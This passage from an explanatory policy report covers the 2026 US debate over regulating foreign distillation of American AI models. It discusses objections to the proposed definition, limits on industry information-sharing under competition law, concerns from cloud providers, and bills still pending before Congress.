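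Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, raises another objection, that the American government is inconsistent when it defends its own companies' training on the world's writing as fair use but calls Chinese training on American outputs a malicious attack. This objection is strong against the part of the definition that relies only on terms of service, since many writers would also like to forbid training on their work. It is weaker against the part that covers copiers who use stolen cards and false identities, which is another argument for Maldonado's narrower wording.

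Companies that want to defend themselves together were still sharing little information about distillation in April, because they weren't sure what competition law allowed. Just Security recommends that the competition authorities publish guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014, and that Congress later add an exemption. IAPS wants officials to investigate first which laws hinder sharing, and it warns that any exemption has to preserve competition and privacy.

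American cloud companies object instead that they would have to screen customers and resellers for links to every listed company. An asset freeze would also affect payments and hosting, and could cause problems for American firms whose products use a listed developer's open models.

The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In October, members of both parties proposed a more modest bill that would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance on countering foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.
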